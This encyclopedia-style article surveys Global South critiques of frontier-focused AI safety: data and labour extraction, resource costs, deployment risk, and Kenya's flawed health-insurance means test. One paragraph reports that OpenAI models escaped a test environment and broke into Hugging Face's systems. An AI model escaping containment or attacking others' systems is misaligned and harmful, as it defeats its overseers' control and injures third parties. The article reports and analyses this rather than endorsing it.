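# Global South and non-Western critiques of which AI harms count as safety

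## What "AI safety" came to mean and who disputes it

AI safety, in its broadest sense, is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments and AI developers have mostly used the term more narrowly, to mean testing the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, for severe dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and preparing for the possibility that people lose control of them. Scholars, campaigners and governments in Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Caribbean object to this narrower meaning, though they disagree on what should replace it. Many say it reflects the priorities of a few rich countries and overlooks harms their own populations already face.

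Suppose a government institute tests a new language model before release, finds that it gives no real help to someone trying to make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and passes it. A year later, another country's welfare ministry builds the model into software that decides who receives a cash grant. The software rejects some people who qualify, and the ministry has no appeals office. Which of these is a matter of AI safety, the weapons test or the refused grant?

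*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) treats both the risks of frontier models and the harms of ordinary technologies as safety problems. Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, calls the worries about frontier models legitimate. But she says ordinary technologies, such as a welfare system without appeal, already threaten livelihoods where public institutions have few resources. She argues that a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a new country because the institutions around it are different.

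It is hard to say how often this happens because few people check. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published outside audits of deployed systems across Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific in a decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. Two national audits that Magaard draws on, of a child-welfare risk model and of an algorithm for matching people to jobs, remain unreleased. There are too few audits to show whether most of these systems are harmful or harmless.

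### How the narrow meaning took hold

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guidance note from the weeks before the meeting, officials wrote that AI safety had no universally agreed meaning. They proposed a wide definition, "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. That definition easily covers a refused grant. For the summit, however, they chose two kinds of risk: misuse, as when a model helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They also limited the discussion to frontier models and a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, which probably excluded many of the algorithms that score people for public services.

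The officials argued that existing forums should deal with other harms, including misinformation, bias and mass automation, and that the summit should not duplicate that work. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Global Partnership on AI. This division of labour is sensible for a country that belongs to those forums, but governments like Malawi's and Bolivia's had no seat in them. The Hiroshima process began in the G7, the Council of Europe is a European body, and most OECD members are rich. The Global Partnership had a broader membership, which included India and Brazil.

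Participants at Bletchley also raised wider harms. In the chair's statement, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability particularly pressing. It also recorded suggestions that societal risks might pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. A roundtable summary from the UK government (2023) calls some of these risks an "existential threat" to democracy, although others in the debate use "existential" only for human extinction.

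Objections also came from richer countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who had months earlier dismissed "frontier model" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing products from regulation.

Governments then built AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models, around the narrow meaning. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) traces the institutes in the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada back to the Bletchley summit. According to Orembo, the institutes mainly test whether a model can assist with biological or chemical weapons, enable cyberattacks, deceive its evaluators or act on its own in unsafe ways, and they depend on voluntary arrangements with the companies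 for access. Some governments have since renamed theirs security institutes, which narrows the meaning further under the definitions that Segun and colleagues use. They define security as protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference, whereas safety covers unintended harm, including large social and economic effects.

The resulting programme of testing and policy, the frontier safety agenda, is largely about catastrophic risk, which is the chance of very large, sudden or irreversible harm. Authors set different thresholds for "catastrophic".

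In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive over a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic suspended access to them until officials lifted the restrictions. Weeks later OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that the first accounts of both episodes treated risk as a property of the model. They argue that this view leaves companies and their technical evaluators to manage the risk and marginalizes questions of rights and accountability. They note that an independent investigation of the break-in excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human design decisions that contributed to the incident.

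That is a fair criticism of how people told the story, but the break-in also supports those who worry about frontier dangers. Models left a test environment and attacked another organisation's computers, which is close to what British officials had worried about in 2023. Anyone who wants a wider definition of safety now has to include harms like the refused grant without treating frontier dangers as speculation.

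### The three risk groups of the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups.

| Risk group | Meaning | What the 2026 edition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
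| Malfunctions | A system fails to operate as its developer or user intended | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Harm results from the wide deployment of capable AI across society and the economy | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The official science of AI safety already includes some social harms. The glossary describes systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities", which is close to what many critics say. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues later dropped these to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, where they think uncertainty is highest, and to complement the work of others, including a new United Nations scientific panel. The glossary defines the safety of an AI system more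 narrowly still, as being unlikely to cause harm "through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which leaves out systemic risks.

The refused grant only partly fits this scheme. If the software misreads a document and rejects a valid claim, the section on reliability covers that malfunction. But if it applies a harsh rule as the ministry intended, it hasn't malfunctioned. In either case, the scheme has no obvious place for the missing appeals office.

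Which harms fall under each heading depends a good deal on who chooses the examples. Segun and colleagues applied the three categories from the 2025 edition, which they call the gold standard of the field, to African cases. Under malicious use they put police facial recognition in Uganda and street cameras in Zimbabwe that activists fear will be used for surveillance. The officials who planned the Bletchley summit had written about "bad actors" and misuse by non-state groups. In the African paper, the possible misuser is often the state, and the tool is often older and cheaper than a frontier model.

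### Model risk, deployment risk and the parts of a risk

Orembo separates two sources of danger. Model risk comes from what an AI model can do, such as deceive people or help with a weapon. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the institutions and people where it is used, and includes discrimination, exclusion, surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge.

The distinction between them is useful but imprecise. One of Orembo's examples is a medical translation model that fails in a language its developers never tested. The failure happens in deployment, but its cause is in the model, which was trained on too little text in that language. Researchers call such a language low-resource, meaning it has little machine-readable text for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. A better test before release could catch this failure, but no test of the model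 could make up for the welfare ministry's lack of an appeals office.

Disaster researchers have long divided a risk into the hazard (what can go wrong), the exposure (how many people it can reach) and the vulnerability (how badly it hurts them). In a hypothetical case, the grant software wrongly refuses 2 claims in every 100, and 50,000 people apply, so 1,000 people lose money they were owed. In a country where an appeals office corrects nine in ten of these errors within a month, 100 people suffer lasting loss. In a country without one, all 1,000 do. The hazard and exposure are the same in both countries, but ten times as many people suffer lasting loss in the second because its applicants are more vulnerable.

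Bengio and colleagues define a hazard in much the same way, and define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. They also warn that risks may show up differently across countries because infrastructure, institutions and rates of AI use vary. But their glossary defines "vulnerability" only in the computer-security sense, as a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A country's weak institutions could be counted under "severity", but the scheme has no separate term for them.

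### Global South, Global Majority and non-Western

The Global South is a political grouping of countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and the Pacific that have less wealth and less say in world institutions. Its members hold no single view on AI. Some authors prefer the term "Global Majority" to stress that these populations make up most of humanity. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), an essay for the Brookings Institution, applies that term to communities in Latin America and the Caribbean, Africa, Oceania, the Middle East, and Central, South and Southeast Asia.

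"Non-Western" covers a different set of countries from "Global South". Japan, South Korea and Singapore are non-Western and rich, and all three have government institutes that test advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues list language models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and the South Korean model EXAONE 4.0 alongside GPT-5 and Claude. An objection to Western dominance may therefore come from a country with considerable influence over the frontier safety agenda.

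The other labels are imprecise too. Okolo calls India's safety institute, launched in January 2025, the first in the Global Majority, but Singapore, which is in a region she includes in that term, already had one. The term also covers the United Arab Emirates, though it has state-sponsored models and a large AI company, G42, with its own frontier safety framework. Okolo also points out that Black, Indigenous, disabled and poor people in rich countries suffer disproportionate harm from AI in health care, welfare and hiring.

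### Three complaints

Critics of the frontier safety agenda say that it leaves out some harms, that some people have no say in which harms count, and that some countries miss the benefits of AI. Speakers often treat these as one criticism, although the remedies differ.

The welfare example illustrates the complaint about harms. Okolo makes this complaint most broadly, arguing that the dominant discussion favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that marginalised communities face today. A government could respond by testing for more kinds of harm without involving anyone new.

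The complaint about decisions concerns who chooses what to test. Orembo reports that at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards. The 2026 safety report's contributor list illustrates the imbalance. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all nominated members of the advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback. The lead, chapter and core writers who list an institution all list one in Europe or North America. Different writers might still have chosen the same risks, since Segun and colleagues, most of them at African institutions, kept the same three headings.

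The complaint about benefits is that much of the world has too little AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw links safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls fair access to computing power and data essential. Diplomats at the UN speak of capacity-building, which means helping countries get the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Expanding access can conflict with reducing harms. Cheaper access would expose more people to systems like the grant software, and more of them would be hurt unless they also had an appeals office.

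Another objection is to broadening the meaning of "safety" at all. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a webinar at the University of Cape Town, records Jantina De Vries asking whether ethics loses its critical edge once safety absorbs it. If surveillance, exploitation and exclusion become safety problems, officials may treat political conflicts as technical faults and mistake preventing harm for achieving justice. Someone can agree with every criticism above and still prefer to reserve the word "safety" for weapons-related testing.

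People who weigh these complaints differently hold four positions. One is that harm begins with the making of AI, through data extraction (taking data or data work from a population while profit and control go elsewhere) and the industry's use of labour and minerals. Another, Orembo's, is that danger depends mainly on where a system is deployed and who deploys it. Several governments consider lack of access to AI the main harm. Some authors in both North and South put catastrophic risk first, arguing that the countries least able to absorb a disaster have the most to fear from one.

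Some researchers have supported more than one of these positions. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) is about severe harm from frontier AI in Africa. Okolo, who had complained a year earlier that safety debates dwell on speculative existential risks, co-wrote it, as did three people who also signed the much broader African agenda of Segun and colleagues.

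## The argument that data, labour and mineral extraction are AI harms

Some scholars, many of them from Africa and Latin America, argue that AI does harm while a model is being built, before anyone can test it. To build a language model, a company gathers text from millions of people, hires workers to label it and remove the worst of it, and fills buildings with hardware that contains copper and other metals.

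Critics argue, roughly, that building AI hurts people before any company releases a model, and that these people have little power to refuse. In the critics' view, officials who define safety by what a model can do miss this part of the harm because they have no reason to look at the people it affects.

The claim about definitions is the easiest to defend. Suppose two companies produce identical models, but one limited the hours its labellers spent on violent material and paid for counselling, while the other did neither. Every test an AI safety institute has would give the same results for both models.

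The evidence is uneven on whether building AI hurts people and whether they could have refused. The argument also lacks an explanation of why these harms should count as AI safety when there are already authorities for labour, privacy and the environment. Officials can reasonably leave a real harm out of their definition of safety if somebody else deals with it, so the case depends on showing that those authorities aren't enough.

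### The colonial comparison

Critics who speak of "data colonialism" compare the collection of personal data with the taking of land and labour under colonial rule. Couldry and Mejias set out one of the main versions of this argument in *Data colonialism* (2018). In a later essay (2022), they agree with other critics that companies continuously extract economic value from human life, and add that the data industry belongs to colonialism's centuries-old relationship with capitalism. This history matters for the remedy because a better consent form might settle a complaint about privacy, but the same companies would still own the data and the infrastructure.

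In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that technology companies now seek the kind of control over Africa that colonial governments took by force, and that they present it as help. In 2016, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa with satellite images and computer vision. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to say where Africans live, and she likens its talk of humanitarian aid to the colonial claim to know what people need. She also dislikes talk of "mining" people for data because it treats them as raw material.

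Birhane names nobody whom the map injured, and it could help an aid agency find villages that a census missed. Her complaint is about who had the right to make it. Making it without that right could be a serious wrong even if nobody was harmed, but it is harder to call a safety problem than an injury. Her example of digital lending has clearer victims. Lenders judge borrowers by data from their phones, including browsing history and location, and she argues that these lenders profit by keeping poor people in debt. Two of the most prominent lending apps in Kenya, Branch and Tala, operated from California when she wrote.

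Birhane objects to a business model in which large foreign firms impose their own values and crowd out local products. As evidence of dependence, she cites a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses. She doesn't reject AI, or even AI from the West, and she praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to detect early disease in cassava plants.

The comparison has had supporters inside the industry too. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, an AI company in London, when they wrote *Decolonial AI* (2020) with Marie-Therese Png of Oxford. They use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They find it where automated decisions keep one group below another, where the industry exploits people who are already marginalised, and where rules concentrate power and assets in a few hands.

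Mohamed and colleagues also point out that companies need people to test their tools on. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the company meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. This fits Nigeria better than Kenya, because the company had already worked on the 2016 American election before Kenya voted.

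Three years before Bletchley, Mohamed and colleagues objected to how people used the word "safety". The 2017 Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Mohamed and colleagues argue that the principles failed to separate social safety from technical safety, and overlooked that conflict zones in developing countries feel the risks to peace first.

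Paola Ricaurte Quijano, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, takes the argument furthest. In *Ethics for the majority world* (2022), she describes AI as a source of global violence that begins with the taking of data, continues as algorithms come to govern people's lives, and ends in automated decisions for which responsibility has shifted elsewhere. In *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (2025), she adds that researchers who look only for bias and system failure miss the rest of a system's life cycle, from the natural resources and labour that go into it to its disposal.

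Her main example is similar to the refused grant. Walter Ferguson, a calypso singer from Costa Rica, sang about losing his pension after a computer identified him to officials as having money and property. He knew the computer was wrong, but he still couldn't get the pension back.

Ricaurte Quijano concludes that harm is inherent in the AI that the largest corporations build. This is hard to test because her definition of violence includes any institution that gives one group a significant social advantage over another, which would cover most industries and many schools. If she is right, safety officials can do little, since no inspection could remove a harm that is part of the product's purpose.

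Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, compares how people in rich and poor countries describe the risks of AI. By her account, Northern institutions worry about biased systems and platforms that damage democracy, as well as runaway AI and autonomous weapons. Southern writers add questions about the industry itself, such as who owns the cables and data centres, who holds the patents, and who mines the minerals and labels the data. Png grants that mainstream accounts of harm increasingly include the energy used to train a model, but says they still neglect water, chemical waste and the obscure chain of traders between a mine and a laptop.

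Png doubts that more seats for Southern delegates would be enough. Poorer countries can join a discussion while the agenda and the distribution of money stay the same. She and others call this the "paradox of participation". She cites an inventory in which 58% of AI governance frameworks came from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa, which has more than a sixth of the world's people.

Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, who also co-wrote the African agenda with Segun and colleagues, is more concerned with inequality between countries. Adams's 2024 book, *The New Empire of AI*, devotes chapters to AI's material world and its division of labour. Adams also argues that rich countries won't escape the effects, because growing inequality will drive migration and political instability. This gives their governments a selfish reason to care, which most other versions of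 the argument do not.

### What exported data is worth

Danish (2026) says in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* that large AI companies already take data from developing countries, send it abroad and process it into training material. Danish works for the South Centre, an intergovernmental policy body of developing countries, but the April essay gives a personal view. Danish does not estimate what the data is worth, but asks the UN's new scientific panel on AI to do so and to find ways for the countries of origin to keep more of the value, much as some governments demand a larger share of the value of their minerals.

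The panel would find that difficult, because the price depends on whether people sell their data one by one or together. One person's posts would sell for close to nothing, since they add almost nothing to a model that has learned from much of the internet. All the text in a widely spoken African language might sell for a good deal, because a company that wants to sell a chatbot to its speakers can't easily do without it. If people sell together, somebody has to act for them, and it doesn't have to be the government. Png describes an Indigenous movement that claims the right to control data about its own communities and lands, which can put it in conflict with the state.

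Mohamed and colleagues recount that the governments of India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they felt it didn't represent their interests.

Danish and Birhane would probably disagree about AI companies paying Nigeria a royalty for its citizens' data. The royalty would address much of Danish's complaint. But the companies would also be treating people as a natural resource, which is the attitude Birhane objects to, and she might well think the payment made it worse.

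### The people who label the data

Developers need people to label images and text so that models can learn from them. Png says companies often hire these workers in the Global South to save on labour costs, through firms such as Samasource and platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some employers have withheld pay, and workers in countries with weak labour laws are especially vulnerable. Mohamed and colleagues say that in extreme cases prisoners do the labelling.

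Some of this work makes AI safer for everyone else. CITAP's *AI governance for the majority world*, an account of a discussion from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, mentions that ChatGPT relied on outsourced workers in Kenya to remove hate speech and violence. Somebody has to read such material to label it. Suppose 50 workers each read 200 violent passages a day so that 100 million users see almost none. The product becomes much safer for its users, but the exposure is concentrated on the 50 workers. An evaluator who looks only at the finished model's output would see the benefit to users and miss the harm to workers.

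The size of the harm is harder to establish. Mohamed and colleagues write that labelling pays very low rates and that employers give little thought to working conditions or support. Png also describes the work as low-paid. Neither source gives a wage, the hours that people spend on disturbing material or the share who fall ill. Together they give good reason to think that the work is hazardous, but not enough evidence to compare it with other hazardous jobs in the same countries.

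The number of people at risk is also uncertain. Segun and colleagues cite an industry association's figure of almost two million digital workers in Kenya, but it appears to include outsourced digital work other than labelling. They worry that automation will destroy outsourced jobs. A Kenyan labeller could easily share that worry and also want the job to be less harmful.

### Water, electricity and metals

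AI depends on undersea cables, minerals, and data centres that need a great deal of electricity and water, but talk of "the cloud" makes it sound weightless. The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), an account of the launch of Adams's book, suggests that such talk also makes AI seem like something nobody owns or has to answer for.

Segun and colleagues report that data centres in the United States directly consumed about 21.2 billion litres of water in 2014 and 66 billion in 2023. At 50 litres a person a day, the later figure would supply about 3.6 million people for a year. That isn't much for a country of that size, but each data centre draws its water from a particular place. A hypothetical site that consumes a million litres a day uses as much as 20,000 people would at the same rate. It would leave nobody short beside a full river, but could do real damage in a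 dry district where farmers already compete for water.

The national total is a poor measure of the harm, which depends on how much water each site takes, where it comes from, and who else needs it. Segun and colleagues expect some communities in water-poor African countries to resist large data centres, although they add that closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, may ease the problem.

Segun and colleagues are concerned that data centres' electricity use harms Africa wherever the data centres are, because the continent suffers disproportionately from climate change. They cite a 2024 International Energy Agency report that put the consumption of the world's data centres at nearly 460 terawatt-hours a year, and an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could add about 1.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2030. They acknowledge that developers of newer models seem to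 be looking for ways to use less energy.

The link to mining is weaker. *RARE/EARTH* (Nelson, 2025) connects AI to copper mines in Chile and lithium extraction in Central Africa. For cobalt, Png relies on a European Parliament report which says that mining for lithium-ion batteries has already damaged the environment and that AI will probably increase demand. But the report describes these as batteries for electric cars and smartphones. Most of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Png gives no figure for how much of the metal goes into AI hardware, which we would need to know to determine how much of a Congolese miner's injury to attribute to AI.

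The figures for water and electricity have a similar problem, because data centres also store photographs and stream films. So do the figures for electronic waste, which include discarded fridges and phones. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, according to a UN report that Segun and colleagues cite, and about 15,000 tons of such waste go to the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, where informal recyclers risk their health. AI companies add to this waste when they replace their processors, and only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on it. But the totals don't show whether AI's share is large or small.

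### Occupational safety as a test

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that these are injustices rather than failures of AI safety, just as a car's crash-test rating doesn't depend on whether miners were injured digging the iron for it.

Occupational safety is a useful test of this objection because everyone agrees it is a kind of safety. In the 1920s, American factory workers who painted watch dials with radium fell ill, and some died, although the watches did little harm to their wearers. A labour inspector today would call that factory unsafe however good the watches were. By the same standard, a labeller who falls ill after months of reading about violence has been harmed by a failure of workplace safety. The harm would also count under the broad definition British officials proposed before Bletchley, which included psychological harm.

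The comparison with workplace safety fits the critics' other complaints less well. An inspector who checks a workplace for hazards doesn't normally set its wages. Low pay is a matter for labour law, data taken without permission for privacy law, and a dry well for environmental law. Facebook's population map doesn't fit any ordinary meaning of safety. Birhane objects that a foreign company drew the map on its own authority. An official who treated this as a safety issue might check the map for errors, find none and dismiss the complaint. Jantina De Vries's worry that political questions lose their force when they are treated as safety questions applies strongly here.

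Even for the data labeller, treating the harm as an occupational safety problem suggests that the labour ministry should handle it. Engineers who run crash tests don't inspect mines, and AI safety institute staff may know a lot about cyberattacks but very little about trauma.

The critics' best reply is that labour inspectors lack authority across borders. A Kenyan inspector could visit a contractor's office in Nairobi but might have no power over the client in California that chose the material and set the price, while an American regulator could question the client but has no authority in Nairobi. The developer deals with both ends, so a safety institute could ask it to report how many people labelled disturbing material, for how many hours and with what support, alongside the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. This would add only modestly to the institute's work and would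 supply figures that the literature lacks.

It is harder to think of an equally simple request about minerals, because the metal passes through many traders and manufacturers before it reaches a data centre. Environmental harms are easier to report, and the International AI Safety Report covered them in its 2025 edition before narrowing its scope. People in the field have therefore already treated one harm of building AI as part of their subject.

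### Consent, wages and local elites

The word "colonial" is also a poor fit in some ways, because colonial governments took land and forced people to work, whereas a Kenyan labeller applies for the job and receives a wage, and a borrower chooses to download the app. Birhane acknowledges that the companies don't use brute force, and Mohamed and colleagues concede that labelling work can bring economic development and flexible hours.

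Consent matters, but safety law gives it limited weight. An employer who leaves a blade unguarded isn't excused because a worker needed the money enough to accept the risk. That labellers agreed to the work and earn money from it is therefore a better objection to the colonial comparison than to protecting them. The objection also doesn't apply to everyone the argument says is harmed. Nobody asked the people on Facebook's map, and a town that shares its water with a data centre may have had no say.

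Local elites are a more serious difficulty, because they can also profit from the businesses being criticised. Birhane discusses the mobile money service of Safaricom, a Kenyan telecoms company. When she wrote, the Kenyan government owned 35% of Safaricom, the British company Vodafone controlled 40%, and mainly wealthy foreign investors held the rest. She reports that its 2019 profit of $620 million went into dividends. If Safaricom paid out all of it in proportion to those holdings, the Kenyan state received about $217 million. Birhane mentions the government's stake but directs her criticism at the foreign owners, even though the state that ought to protect borrowers was earning money from the business she compares to colonial exploitation.

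Ricaurte Quijano does say that local elites benefit from imported AI. Png goes further and describes conflict between governments and citizens. When Kenya's government introduced a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. This dispute between Kenyan groups and their own government is hard to explain in an account that only sets foreign companies against Africans.

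The foreign powers involved include China as well as Western countries. Segun and colleagues report that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. Png notes that some writers call China's digital projects abroad neocolonial, while others see them as an alternative to Western domination.

Mohamed and colleagues anticipated much of this, warning against dividing the world into North and South or powerful and oppressed, and against scholars speaking for the oppressed. Png wants data workers themselves to take part in AI governance. She says expert-led bodies now exclude them as unskilled, although nobody can write good protections for the work without them.

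## The argument that danger depends on where a system is deployed

Some harms begin only when an institution uses a finished model, as when a ministry wrongly refuses someone a cash grant. Better conditions for data labellers wouldn't help that person. Orembo has harms of this kind in mind when she separates deployment risk from model risk. A frontier test can't detect them, because they depend on who uses the model and where.

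Lending software that judges applicants by their payslips and bank statements can make a reasonable guess about nearly everyone in a country where nine in ten adults have both. But where only two in ten do, it has almost no information about the other eight, and a cautious lender will reject most of them. Orembo's own examples include credit scoring that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance, and digital identity schemes that citizens can't realistically refuse.

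Few people at a safety institute would dispute that danger depends on where a system is deployed, since nobody designed weapons tests to certify systems for lending. The disagreement is over how other people interpret a passing result. At the UN's Geneva dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety carries over from one country to another when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo replies that Guterres assumed countries already agree on what safety is. A ministry that trusts a foreign test result may skip checks that only it can make.

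### Transparency without courts or newspapers

Orembo also thinks many safety rules work only against a "safe background". They depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and connectivity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. She writes that these institutions "convert disclosure into consequences".

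Imagine that the lender discloses in a transparency report that its software wrongly rejects 3% of applicants with payslips and 15% of those without. In a country with everything on Orembo's list, a journalist writes about the gap and the data regulator demands an explanation. A rejected shopkeeper takes her tax records to court and shows that she could have repaid the loan. In another country, the same report has no effect because the newspapers have no reporter to spare, the regulator has a law to enforce but hardly any staff, and the shopkeeper trades in cash and has no records.

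Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, who worked at Google, made a similar argument five years earlier in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). Their subject was fairness, the effort to stop algorithms from treating some groups worse than others. They begin with the bans and moratoria on facial recognition that campaigners had won in the United States. They attribute these wins to decades of research on how to measure bias, public datasets and freedom of information laws, companies that respond to complaints, officials who understand technology, and active media. They doubt that most other countries have all of these.

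Countries that have these institutions still make serious mistakes. In the 2010s the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Journalists and courts took years to stop the scheme, but the government eventually refunded the money. Orembo grants that institutions in rich countries are imperfect. Her argument is more convincing about how long a harm lasts than about whether it happens.

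Poorer countries may already have the relevant laws. Segun and colleagues count 36 of 54 African countries with data protection laws, and say the problem is enforcing them.

### Shared phones and missing people

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people for about an hour each, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and policy. All had spent at least ten years working on social justice or with marginalised communities, and 24 of them lived in India. The researchers also examined Indian uses of algorithms since 2009, when the government introduced Aadhaar, its biometric identity scheme. Because they interviewed experts and did not count cases, their study is better evidence of how these systems fail than of how often they fail.

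One cause of failure is that a database record may not correspond to one person. Indian women often borrow phones, so an app that identifies people by phone number mixes their data with someone else's. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of the household may answer for his wife, and the surveyor records his answers as hers. About half of India's population had no internet access when the researchers wrote.

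Even accurate data can mislead. One interviewee pointed out that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks its owner as the richest person in a village. Popular lending apps treated daily calls to one's parents and more than 58 stored contacts as signs of a good borrower. Interviewees thought the designers had pictured a middle-class male borrower, although studies show that women repay small loans at high rates.

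Automation can also remove the people who used to correct mistakes. Interviewees described front-line officials and office staff who had helped poor Indians sort out problems with their benefits. One interviewee explained that when a central server makes the decision, people don't know why the welfare has stopped or whom to ask. The researchers add that Indian governments adopted AI for important decisions early and enthusiastically, while few journalists, researchers or activists were in a position to question it.

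Retraining a foreign model on local data can also go wrong. Police in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service built by retraining a Western model on photographs of Bollywood and regional film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting only the model can be "window dressing". Segun and colleagues go further, advising against using AI for predictive policing and credit scoring even with good local data, because they consider it inherently bad at such social predictions.

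Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds safety tools for AI, objected in 2025 to the idea that everyone means the same thing by safety. It argues that engineers who try to align a model with "human values" assume that the model's users share values with one another and with its makers. Tattle asks who should settle the question: the companies that pay for a system, the governments where it operates, or the people who live with its effects. It wants separate lists of risks for the places where developers intend to use their models.

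This objection is strong when a chatbot has to decide what counts as an insult. It is weaker for help with making a pathogen, which is dangerous whatever the user's culture. It has little bearing on the refused grant, because the applicant qualifies under the ministry's own rules and recognizing the mistake doesn't require a different set of values.

### How Kenya set its health insurance premiums

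In October 2024 Kenya replaced its health insurance fund with a Social Health Authority. Workers in the informal economy, who make up 83% of the workforce, now must pay 2.75% of their household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. Most have no payslips or tax records, so the authority estimates what they earn.

It uses a proxy means test, which predicts a household's living standard from things that are easy to observe. A volunteer helps the family answer questions on a phone about its roof, its toilet and whether it owns a radio. The software multiplies each answer by a weight and adds up the results. According to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the formula has 43 variables, with separate weights for towns and the countryside. Officials used a 2021 survey of 17,000 households to choose weights that predict the logarithm of each household's consumption per person.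 This is linear regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning.

This kind of regression pulls estimates towards the middle. Suppose two households give identical answers, but one lives on 12,000 shillings a month and the other on 28,000. The formula produces the same estimate for both, which might be 20,000, and charges each 550. At 2.75% of their real income, the poorer household should have paid 330 and the richer one 770.

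Lighthouse Reports worked with the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored and The Guardian to measure these errors. They rebuilt the formula from four fifths of the survey and tested it on the rest. It overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and got only 16% right. Of the households in the poorest 40%, it placed 39% above that group. The formula was more likely to miss a household's poverty if the home had electricity, if most of its members were female, or if the head of the household had finished secondary school.

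The authority disclosed the variables and the general form of the equation but not the weights, so the reconstruction may differ from the real system. The pattern of errors is still credible, because economists already knew that these tests are inaccurate at the extremes. Lighthouse Reports cites an earlier study of four countries in which such tests failed to identify between 44% and 71% of poor households.

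Officials knew about the problem before the launch. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) quotes David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design. He said the designers could reduce mistakes about either the poor or the rich, and that the government chose to assess the rich correctly. He reasoned that a rich person who was undercharged would never complain, whereas a poor person could appeal.

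Days before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight told officials that the system was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The firm blamed outdated survey data that included too few very poor families. It suggested adjustments but estimated they would improve predictions for low-income households by only 7%. When the reporters tested the adjusted version on the survey, it put 47% of low-income households in the correct payment band, compared with 54% for the original. The authority later told them it was using the original, but neither it nor Safaricom, which helped run the system, would explain what happened to the adjustments.

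The authority defends the tool by saying that 92% of informal households are assessed at 850 shillings a month or less, Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. This doesn't show that the assessments are accurate, because a family that owes 300 but is billed 800 is included in the 92%. The authority also says the old fund was unfair to low earners because informal workers paid the same fee whatever their income. That is true, but the fee was 500 shillings and membership was voluntary. By the authority's figures, more than half of informal households now face a compulsory charge above 500.

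### What happened when people complained

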